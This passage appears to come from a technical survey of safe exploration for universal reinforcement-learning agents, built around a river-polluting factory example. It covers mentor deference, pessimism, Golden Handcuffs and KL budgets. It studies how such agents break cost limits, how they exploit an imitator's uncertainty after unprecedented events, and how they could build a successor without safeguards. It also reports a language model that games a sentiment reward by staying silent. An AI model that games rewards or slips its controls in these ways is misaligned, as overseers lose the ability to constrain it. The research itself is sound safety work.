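Suppose each dirty step costs 1, the limit is 500 and the factory can always run dirty. Then "run dirty for 501 steps" is a plan that breaks the limit from any history, so the agent's total cost passes 500 with probability one. The same holds for limits of 5,000 and 5 million, so the total grows without end. This is also true of a weakly optimal agent, because it can run dirty at every step. Even if clean production earns 0.5 and breaking the limit ends all earnings, the agent still breaks it with probability one.

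A designer might try to keep the total finite by making the probability of exploration fall quickly. An agent that runs dirty with probability $1/t^2$ at step $t$ does so only about 1.6 times on average over its lifetime, but by the lemma it is not asymptotically optimal. Even a probability of $1/t$ can be too low. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring at this rate may miss features of a world that show only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because it would explore only about once across all those steps.

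The other possibility, that the breach becomes inaccessible, may be good or bad. If the cost counts dead fish and the river holds only 400 units of fish, the total stays below 500 only because the fish run out. If someone permanently seals the dirty valve while the total is still low, the limit holds and the fish survive. The theorem does not determine whether the harm or the seal comes first. Suppose the agent can seal the valve itself, and each exploratory act is equally likely to seal it or to cause a cost of 1. The chance of passing a limit of 10 before the valve is sealed is only 1 in 2,048. But the seal has to be permanent, because the agent would also keep trying any sequence of actions that could break it open with a fixed probability.

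The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent will break the lifetime limit. A designer could keep an asymptotically optimal agent within that limit for its first billion steps without affecting its optimality, which depends only on its behavior as time goes to infinity. If the factory closes after 40 years, the agent may never have broken the limit. Leike and colleagues consider concrete rates of convergence likely impossible for such large classes of worlds, so nobody can say in general when the agent will have explored enough or when its exploration will have caused the harm.

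### Why an average budget can survive

Suppose the factory pays the tax of 0.5 per dirty step, so that clean production earns 0.5 and dirty production earns 0.3. With $\gamma=0.99$, each dirty step lowers the agent's value by 0.002. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's value must converge to the optimum, so its probability of taking a dirty step must go to zero. If the damage does not last, the average cost also goes to zero, but the total cost grows without bound. Lattimore and Hutter defined weak optimality by an average so that an agent could make a vanishing share of serious errors, which they believed it must do to learn its true environment.

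This works only because the tax makes clean production the better choice. Without it, the average cost would approach 1.

A single act can also permanently raise the average cost. Suppose each dirty step has a one-in-a-million chance of cracking a pipe, which then leaks forever at a cost of 1 per step. The crack is accessible for as long as the factory can run dirty, so it happens with probability one. The average cost then climbs towards 1, however rarely the agent explored before the crack.

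Guarantees for average budgets therefore rule out such traps by assumption. The usual assumption is that the world is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) calls this the key condition for efficient guarantees. The algorithm in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* needs this condition to guarantee that, with high probability, the total overspend is at most of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps in a world with finitely many states. Over a million steps, that is about 1,000 units before constants and logarithms, or 0.001 per step. The result also assumes that the agent knows the reward and cost of every action from the start and has to learn only where its actions lead.

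*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that such worlds have no duality gap, so the right charge gives the same best value as the budget. The proof relies on a policy that keeps the agent moving among all the states it can return to. If the world has several regions that the agent cannot leave, such a policy may not exist, and the paper leaves open whether the result still holds.

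Restarts can replace this condition. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives an algorithm for which the share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than a chosen margin shrinks to zero.

The regret theorem of Leike and colleagues gives a similar result for worlds that need not be Markov. If the reward is $1-c_t$ and the world is recoverable, the expected average cost of Thompson sampling approaches the lowest that any policy could have achieved. But recoverability is a much stronger assumption when the agent's planning horizon is fixed, as it is with a constant $\gamma$. The world must then allow ever faster recovery from mistakes, and even some weakly communicating worlds do not. A horizon that grows slowly, for instance in proportion to $\sqrt t$, removes this problem for finite weakly communicating worlds, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

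### Is the real world one of these worlds?

The hidden payoffs in the proof, such as endless reward for poisoning a river for the thousandth time, look absurd. A commenter on Cohen's LessWrong post about the paper, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, argued that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so an agent in the real world can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true world exists and that an agent could follow it. But he thought an agent with more realistic uncertainty still has to choose between giving up knowledge that might lead to a better policy and risking destruction.

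The commenter is right about the theorem. Its proof relies on worlds in which the $n$th repetition of a harmful plan is rewarded, and if the class excludes them, an agent may be able to be both safe and asymptotically optimal. AIXI would give each of these worlds a tiny weight, but asymptotic optimality requires success in all of them regardless of weight.

Narrowing the class of worlds takes knowledge, though. If the designer removes every world with a delayed payoff, the agent may miss real delayed payoffs, such as those from a treatment tank whose bacteria start to break down waste only after weeks of feeding. If the designer removes only the worlds in which harmful plans pay off, somebody has to know which plans are harmful.

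In the same discussion, Rohin Shah defended a more modest kind of exploration. Once an agent has a good model of its world, it can try things whose outcome is uncertain but which it is confident will do no permanent damage. Shah's example is trying a new food, which may taste bad but almost certainly isn't poisonous. A sensible engineer would explore the river this way. This is compatible with the theorem, because an agent that explores only where it is confident that it is safe no longer tries everything. Its safety depends on the source of that confidence, and people know that restaurant food is safe largely because others found out which foods are unsafe.

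### Taking the forbidden actions away

If dirty production is the problem, the designer could permanently disable it before the agent starts. The theorem would still apply to the remaining actions. Disabling dirty production protects the limit from this argument only if no sequence of those actions repeatedly creates a recognisable chance of breaking the limit.

Plaut and colleagues describe work on constrained MDPs that assumes the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable for one valve, but harm can also come from a combination of harmless-looking actions, such as releasing warm cooling water on five consecutive days of a drought. If the agent chooses one of ten permitted actions each day, there are 100,000 possible five-day sequences, and whether a sequence is harmful may depend on the weather and on events years earlier.

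A person could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to their own mentor scheme if the person can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent. They doubt that a person will always be able to do so in complex worlds. An engineer may never have carried out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

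### Paying the agent enough to stop

A designer could also violate the No Heaven assumption by giving a reward of 1 for every clean step. Consider an agent that produces cleanly as long as every reward is 1 and switches to Inq, the strongly optimal agent from the last section, after the first lower reward. If the reward never drops, the agent's value approaches 1, the maximum. If it does drop, Inq takes over and becomes optimal from there. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, and it causes no harm on a river where clean production is harmless and always gives a reward of 1.

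So the theorem does need its second premise. Cohen and colleagues accept that an agent could stop exploring if it recognised such an arrangement, but they point out that this is basically the same as freezing its policy. The designer must already know that clean production is the right policy, and one faulty reward reading would make the agent explore.

The arrangement also would not restrain the agents researchers had designed by then. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything whether or not heaven is available.

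A Bayesian agent is easier to deter from trying new schemes. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent believe that rewards could be as low as a large negative number $-L$, while the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent expects good rewards, it sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from a new scheme. Ebtekar and Cohen still add a safe mentor because, they write, an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general worlds.

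### Settling for less than optimality

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. A familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives no reward at first but may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown step. The agent assigns a weight of one half to the possibility that this never happens, and a weight of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to the possibility that it happens at step $i$. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the second action once at step 0 is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

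Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever yield reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better by never trying again. If the action starts yielding reward at step 101, the agent misses half of its possible reward forever, but it makes only finitely many risky attempts. Cohen and colleagues call this caution reasonable, given what their theorem implies about the alternative.

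Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, asked why the paper did not recommend Bayesian optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior. A Bayesian agent chooses less badly between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that it chooses well, as the dirty prior in the last section illustrates.

Someone else asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that would still be useful. Cohen did not think there was a good answer. His only suggestion was a guarantee that the agent will eventually do at least as well as a mentor.

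## Universal agents that defer to a mentor

Several designs offer the guarantee Cohen suggested, that the agent will eventually match a mentor, in a very broad class of worlds. In the river example, the mentor would be the factory's experienced engineer. Plaut and colleagues' agents also ask a mentor for help, but they need a mentor whose policy an ordinary algorithm could learn and a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. A universal agent needs only an infinite list of possible worlds and possible mentors that includes the true world and the true mentor. Whether it also stays within a lifetime limit depends on when it asks the mentor for help.

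### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their own theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. On most steps, Mentee maximises expected reward according to its mixture, as AIXI does. When there is something to learn, it watches the mentor act instead of experimenting itself. It has one prior over worlds and another over the mentor's possible policies, and it updates the second only after steps the mentor took.

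The rule for deferring resembles Inq's rule for exploring. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for $m$ steps. It defers with probability

$$\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

The $m$ terms for each length $m$ add up to at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these bounds sum to 1 over all lengths. The terms with $k>0$ help keep a stretch of mentoring going once it has begun. Unlike Inq, Mentee also counts information about the mentor and lets the mentor choose the exploratory actions.

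As with Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring goes to zero. By then, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately and would notice if it were earning less than the mentor could. Its value therefore ends up at least as high as the mentor's, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, a trap gave −30 forever, and each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, and deferred to it on about 6.7 per cent of steps. This problem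 was much easier than the one in the theorems, because the agents knew from the start that every square was empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the rest of its behaviour may not be. Suppose the engineer always chooses clean production, so Mentee has to guess what dirty production does. It assigns a 90 per cent chance to dirty production earning 0.8 forever and a 10 per cent chance to it immediately ending all earnings. Dirty production then has an expected value of 0.72 and clean production 0.5, so Mentee chooses dirty production for the expected profit, not to explore. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that generalises badly could destroy itself in this way.

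### The pessimistic agent

A more cautious agent would give more weight to that 10 per cent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe one that plans for the worst case among the worlds it considers likely. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the worlds by their current weight and keeps the likeliest ones until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total.
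2. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of these worlds, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Call that value $Y$.
3. It draws one world and one mentor policy at random from its current beliefs. Let $X$ be the value of that policy in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example from anywhere between 0 and 2. If $X>Y+Z$, or if $Y=0$, it asks the mentor to act. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

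With $\beta=0.95$, the agent must keep the world in which dirty production ends all earnings, because the other world has a weight of only 0.9. The worst case for dirty production is then 0, so the agent chooses clean production. With $\beta=0.85$, it would ignore the bad world and choose dirty production.

The third and fourth steps make the agent ask more often when the mentor might do much better. If $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, it asks with 15 per cent probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They assume that real rewards never fall below some positive level, which lets the agent stop planning for a reward of zero.

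Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Here an event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action, such as all those in which the factory has just opened a particular valve. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world $\mu$ and $c_E$ is defined in the proof:

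1. Let $\mu_E$ be a world that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let $c_E$ be its prior weight divided by that of $\mu$.
2. The agent's list contains every world that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can check for $E$ cheaply enough, $\mu_E$ is on the list too.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two worlds make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$.
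4. The weight of the true world rarely falls far. The probability that it ever drops to a thousandth of its starting value, for example, is at most one in a thousand.
5. While the weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, the agent must keep it in step 1 of its procedure, because the worlds it leaves out weigh less than $1-\beta$ together. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either finds something better to do or asks the mentor.

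The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. This gives some protection against the tampering discussed earlier. If nobody has ever moved the fish counter upstream, moving it there is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent expects no reward from it.

However, $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. With $w=2^{-100}$ and $c_E=2^{-30}$, limiting the probability of failure to 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about $7\times10^{-42}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could take all the actions for an initial period, after which the true world would have a much larger weight. If that weight reached one half, $1-\beta$ could be about $5\times10^{-12}$.

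### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent goes back to ordinary expected value, using a universal mixture that allows for rewards as low as $-L$. The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected value according to this mixture. It hands control to a mentor in two cases:

- At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. This is how it explores.
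- If the highest expected value that any policy could achieve is −1 or less, a mentor acts. This is the safety trigger.

The first rule bounds the agent's regret against its best mentor. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the expected number of steps out of the first $T$ on which the agent's value is at least $\varepsilon$ below the best mentor's grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. The bound requires the agent to try that mentor often enough, which depends on how many mentors there are. Like asymptotic optimality, it compares values from the agent's current situation, so it leaves out any damage already done.

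The safety trigger deals with such damage by using the wide range of worlds in the universal mixture. The description length of an event $E$, written $K(E)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. For every world that fits the history so far, the mixture contains a twin that behaves identically until $E$ first happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. The twin's program needs only the original program, the description of $E$ and a fixed number of extra instructions. Since $E$ has never happened, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the original.

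Together, the twins have a probability $p$ of at least $2^{-K(E)}$ times a constant. An action that causes $E$ leads to a value of $-L$ in the twins and at most 1 elsewhere, so its expected value is at most

$$1\cdot(1-p)-L\,p=1-(L+1)\,p.$$

This is below −1 when $L+1$ exceeds $2/p$. The agent then prefers any action with a value above −1, and hands over to the mentor if there is none. Other twins give a reward of 1 forever after $E$, but they can't offset this because the most the agent can gain is tiny compared with $L$.

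Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" proof uses the same kind of world, but with a hidden reward that forces an asymptotically optimal agent to repeat every plan. The hidden penalty here keeps the agent from acting first.

Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ depends only on the programming language, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. This is stronger than the pessimistic agent's guarantee in two ways. It is certain instead of merely probable, and it doesn't depend on the weight of the true world. The argument uses only what the mixture contains, so it would still hold if a second AIXI upstream put the true world outside the mixture. The regret bound would not.

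### Passing a total cost of B as an event

Suppose each dirty step costs 1, clean steps cost nothing and the lifetime limit $B$ is 500. The total cost first exceeds $B$ on the 501st dirty step, an event that a short program can recognise by counting. Storing the number 500 adds about nine bits to the program's length, plus a few to mark where the number ends. If $L$ is large enough for this event, the agent never takes the step that breaks the limit unless a mentor has already broken it. So if the mentors always keep within the limit, the factory never exceeds it.

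The same $L$ also rules out actions that the designer meant to allow. "The first dirty step" has a shorter description than "the 501st dirty step", so the agent won't take that step either. More generally, Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent can cause the $n$th occurrence of an event only if

$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

To rule out the 501st dirty step with this formula, $L$ must be about 40,000 times as large as it must be to rule out the first. With $L$ that large, the agent takes none of the first 501 dirty steps itself. If the designer meant to allow the agent 500 dirty steps, that whole allowance in effect goes to the mentors.

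A limit on harm is harder to enforce when the harm depends on how the river responds. The theorem covers only events that a program can recognise from the history and the current action, before the next percept arrives. "The recorded total has passed 500" becomes true only after the harm is done. The agent then hands over at once and the mentor can shut it down, but the limit has already been broken.

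Preventing the breach requires $E$ to be "this action will take the total past 500", and a program that recognises such actions must model the river's ecology well enough to predict the cost. If that takes 1,000 bits, $L$ must be at least $2^{1000}$. A designer who knows that clean production is harmless and that no dirty step costs more than 1 could use a simpler event, "running dirty while the total is above 499". The pessimistic agent has the same problem, because its theorem defines events in the same way.

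### The price of a large L

A larger $L$ covers more events but also triggers more handovers. For the highest expected value to be −1 or less, the mixture must give a probability of at least $1/L$ to negative rewards, averaged over the future with the usual discounting. (This includes the chance that the rewards stop altogether.) True rewards are never negative, so all of this probability is a prediction error, and the total of such errors is limited for the same reason as in the first section. Ebtekar and Cohen calculate that the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger applies is at most

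$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w.$$

With $K(E)+C=30$, $L$ must be at least $2^{30}$, about a billion. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=2^{-100}$, the upper bound is then $2^{30}\times100\times69.3$, or about $7\times10^{12}$ steps. At one step per second, that is roughly 236,000 years of the mentor's time. Each additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the bound. The real number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out the engineer running the factory for its entire existence.

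The scheduled exploration takes up more of the mentor's time. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on this exploration is 52 per cent of the first billion steps and 7 per cent of the first trillion.

The bound on regret contains $L$ squared. With the same numbers and a single mentor, it is uninformative until the agent has taken more than $10^{61}$ steps. So a designer who chooses $L=2^{30}$ has a proof of safety that applies from the first step, but no useful proof of performance within any realistic lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether the trade-off can be acceptable in practice.

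### A budget on how far the agent strays

Both safety theorems have a version for actions that a mentor would never take. The agent avoids all of these actions, provided a program can recognise them with little computation (for the pessimistic agent) or they have a short description (for Golden Handcuffs). But a human engineer can't be written as a short program, so a designer could instead train a model to imitate the engineer and limit how far the agent may depart from it.

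Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this method, which developers were using to fine-tune language models. It measures the departure of the agent's policy $\pi$ from a base policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

If the base policy runs dirty once in a thousand steps, an agent that always runs dirty adds about 10 bits of divergence per step. If the base policy never runs dirty, even a small chance that the agent will makes the divergence infinite. A budget on the total divergence over the agent's lifetime would therefore be very safe if the base policy were the engineer's own.

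A learned imitator differs from the engineer, and the divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose the engineer never opens the poison valve, while the imitator opens it 0.5 per cent of the time. By the usual measure of training success, the imitator is nearly perfect. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineer.

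The paper's main theorem shows that the problem gets worse in new situations. Suppose the water temperature reaches 25 degrees for the first time. A Bayesian imitator gives weight to many models of the engineer and, for each one, to a twin that acts identically until the water first reaches 25 degrees and then maximises the factory's earnings. The engineer has never faced such warm water, so all the past data fits the twin as well as the original. If the twin's program is 40 bits longer, the twin keeps at least $2^{-40}$ of the original's weight. The agent can then switch permanently to the twin's behaviour for a total penalty of at most 40 bits.

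In general, let $U$ be the function the agent maximises, $v$ any target just below the best achievable value, and $\xi(h)$ the mixture's probability for the history. After an unprecedented event $E$, there is a policy that achieves more than $v$ and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about

$$K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d,$$

where $d$ is a small constant. The last complexity is that of a single number, which the program needs to search for a good enough policy. The price doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on maximising afterwards.

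Golden Handcuffs uses almost the same twins to the opposite effect. An agent that is open-minded about the world is cautious about new events because they might turn out badly. But an imitator that is open-minded about the engineer can't rule out that the engineer would do something terrible after a new event, and an agent can exploit that uncertainty.

More training data helps very little. With more data, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, such as $\log\log\log t$.

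### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested a budget of this kind on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the same model without further training played the student. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

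With the larger budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With the smaller budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 88.7 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 84.7 per cent.

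A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep responding with silence in even one conversation out of 22,000, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple pattern that the imitator failed to rule out, but the behaviour in the theorem is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for a different reason.

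The choice of KL divergence doesn't cause this problem. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on the total change in probabilities would be worse. Even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the engineer, the only actions that would become more likely under that limit are those that maximise the agent's reward.

### An imitator that asks

Their remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a more cautious one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps the most likely models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability.

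Suppose three models of the engineer assign clean production probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.8. The imitator runs clean with probability 0.8, the lowest of the three. It never runs dirty, because the second model gives dirty production a probability of zero. The remaining 20 per cent of the time, it asks the engineer.

If the engineer's true policy is among the models, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action. The KL formula divides by this probability, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the engineer. An agent that stays within a budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the engineer, and if the budget is finite, the agent never does what the engineer would never do. To keep the true policy among the models with a probability of 99 per cent, the imitator must include models whose weight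 is as little as 1 per cent of the true policy's prior weight, or less.

Without an agent that maximises reward, the imitator asks the mentor less and less often. The sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is finite. For example, asking with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would satisfy this condition and result in about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the mentor had always acted. The bound covers a breach of a lifetime limit and doesn't require the world to restart.

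They illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 recommendations in a run.

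An agent that uses this imitator as its base policy may have no action available, because the most likely models may disagree so completely that every action has probability zero. The agent must then be allowed to do nothing or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test such an agent because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. They mention training several models and comparing their predictions, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

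### When precedent is not enough

The Golden Handcuffs agent treats good and bad novelty alike. A treatment tank that would clean the discharge and double the fish stock is as unprecedented as a spill, so the agent won't switch it on until a mentor has. The step number can also trigger a handover, because "it is now step 1,000" is a simple event. With a large $L$, a mentor therefore acts throughout the early steps and again at later steps whose numbers have short descriptions. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adding more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

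The mentors must also stay within the limit themselves, even in situations they did not create. For example, the agent might let a reservoir run low, as mentors have done before, and hand control to an engineer just as a drought begins. The engineer would never have let the reservoir run low before a drought, but may now have no harmless option left. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions, and leave open how often a mentor can be trusted in such conditions.

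A precedent also gives little indication of how often an action is acceptable. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, its long-run share of heads stays above one half. If heads stands for dirty production at a cost of 1 per step, the mentor exactly meets an average budget of 0.5 and the agent exceeds it, even though the mentor has already taken every action the agent takes. An observer will eventually become 99 per cent sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. The safety theorem allows this because the mentor may take the final step that makes the observer sure.

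Harms without a short description need an enormous $L$. But many complicated harms are instances of a new kind of event that is simpler to describe, and these cause no difficulty. It might take hundreds of bits to specify a poisonous mixture of twelve chemicals, but "releasing anything other than the usual effluent" is much shorter, and the agent won't be the first to do that. The dangerous cases are complicated combinations of familiar actions, such as a particular order of valve settings over a week. If the simplest event that covers such a combination takes 200 bits to describe, including $C$, the bound on handovers rises to about $10^{64}$ steps.

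Finally, the agent might build a successor without a safety trigger. A mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. If nobody has ever installed new control software at the factory, doing so is a simple unprecedented event, and the agent will leave it to a mentor. But if an engineer updates the software every month, there is already a precedent, so the agent may install new software itself.

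## What can be computed about costs and policies

No program can exactly compute the expected value that triggers the Golden Handcuffs agent's handovers, because that value depends on a universal mixture. Checking in advance whether a policy will stay within its limit poses a similar problem, since the answer may depend on infinitely many future steps.

### Levels of difficulty

Suppose one program controls the factory, another simulates the river, and neither uses randomness. Each step costs 0 or 1. Questions about such a system fall into levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

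| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable ($\Delta_1$) | Find the answer and stop | What is the total cost after 1,000 steps? |
| Semicomputable ($\Sigma_1$) | Confirm a "yes", but perhaps run forever if the answer is "no" | Does the total cost ever pass 500? |
| Limit-computable ($\Delta_2$) | Make guesses that approach the right answer, with no way to know how close they are | What probability does the universal mixture give to a healthy fish count tomorrow? |
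| $\Delta_3$ | The same, but only with an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop | Does the total cost stay finite? |
| $\Delta_4$ | The same, but only with a device that can also answer this for programs that use the first device | Does the long-run average cost stay within 0.3? |

The mixture's probability for a whole history is semicomputable, which means a program can approach it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of length $\ell$ reproduces the history. The probability for tomorrow's fish count is one such probability divided by another. The estimates of both keep rising, so the estimate of their quotient can move either way.

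The average budget is at the highest level because of how it is defined. "The total never passes 500" means that the total is at most 500 at every step. "The total stays finite" means that there is a step after which every step costs nothing. "The average stays within 0.3" means that for every positive tolerance, there is a step after which the average never exceeds 0.3 by more than that tolerance. An exploring agent can meet an average budget more easily than a lifetime limit, but verifying that it will is generally harder.

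### Where AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argued that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be useful as a guide to practice, because an ordinary program cannot approach anything higher in the hierarchy. They also proved that AIXI is not computable. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could simulate a river that gives a reward of 0 as long as the factory does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. This river would be computable, so the mixture would give it some weight $w$. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its estimate of that policy's value would fall towards 0. But it would estimate that doing something else is worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

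The table gives the levels Leike and Hutter found sufficient. Here $\varepsilon$ is a shortfall in value that the designer will accept.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable world, finite or infinite horizon | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI, finite horizon | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, older definition of value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
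| AIXI, infinite horizon, newer definition of value | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |

The older definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 just before the environment ends, and another gives 0.01 in an environment that continues forever without further reward, an agent using this definition chooses the 0.01. It must also determine which programs in the mixture will produce percepts forever, and in general no program can settle this, even by repeatedly revising its guess. The newer definition counts every reward the agent receives. As long as rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so a program can approach it from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the newer definition throughout, which removes the difference between finite and infinite horizons.

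The abstract of the later paper states that AIXI is not limit-computable. But the paper's proof that an exactly optimal policy can fail to be limit-computable uses a specially built environment, not the universal mixture. The paper proves a weaker result for AIXI itself, which is that with a suitably chosen programming language, even a near-optimal version could be used to solve the halting problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop.

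Exact optimality is harder because of ties. Suppose the charge for a dirty step is exactly 0.3, so that clean and dirty production are both worth 0.5. The agent can only approximate these values, so dirty production may look better by a billionth in one round of calculation and worse in the next. Either choice is optimal, but an agent with a fixed rule for ties must first establish that the two values are equal. A near-optimal agent only has to calculate both values closely enough and take the option that looks better.

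A budget can create this situation, as in the earlier example where the right charge made every policy equally good. A near-optimal agent is easy to compute there, but it may exceed the budget.

When there is no tie, $\varepsilon$ determines how much harm a near-optimal agent can do. With the tax of 0.5 per dirty step and $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that knows the river but runs dirty once every 25 steps forever falls short of the best value by at most 0.009. It is therefore near-optimal for $\varepsilon=0.01$, but it passes a lifetime limit of 500 after about 12,500 steps. A single dirty step loses 0.002 of value, so if the agent doesn't randomise, any $\varepsilon$ below 0.002 rules out dirty steps altogether.

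A charge larger than the step's reward makes the net reward negative, but these results require nonnegative rewards. Looking further ahead can then lower the total as well as raise it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a program may no longer be able to approach the value from below if missing probability means death. If the discount factor is computable, the value should still be limit-computable, because rewards far enough in the future barely affect it.

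Leike and Hutter also construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Under the conditions of the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, this agent's total cost eventually exceeds any lifetime limit.

Limit-computability does not help much when a machine has to act on time. The factory must set its valve at every step using its current guess. If a wrong guess leads it to kill fish, a better guess a year later does not reverse that harm.

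### Predicting a breach

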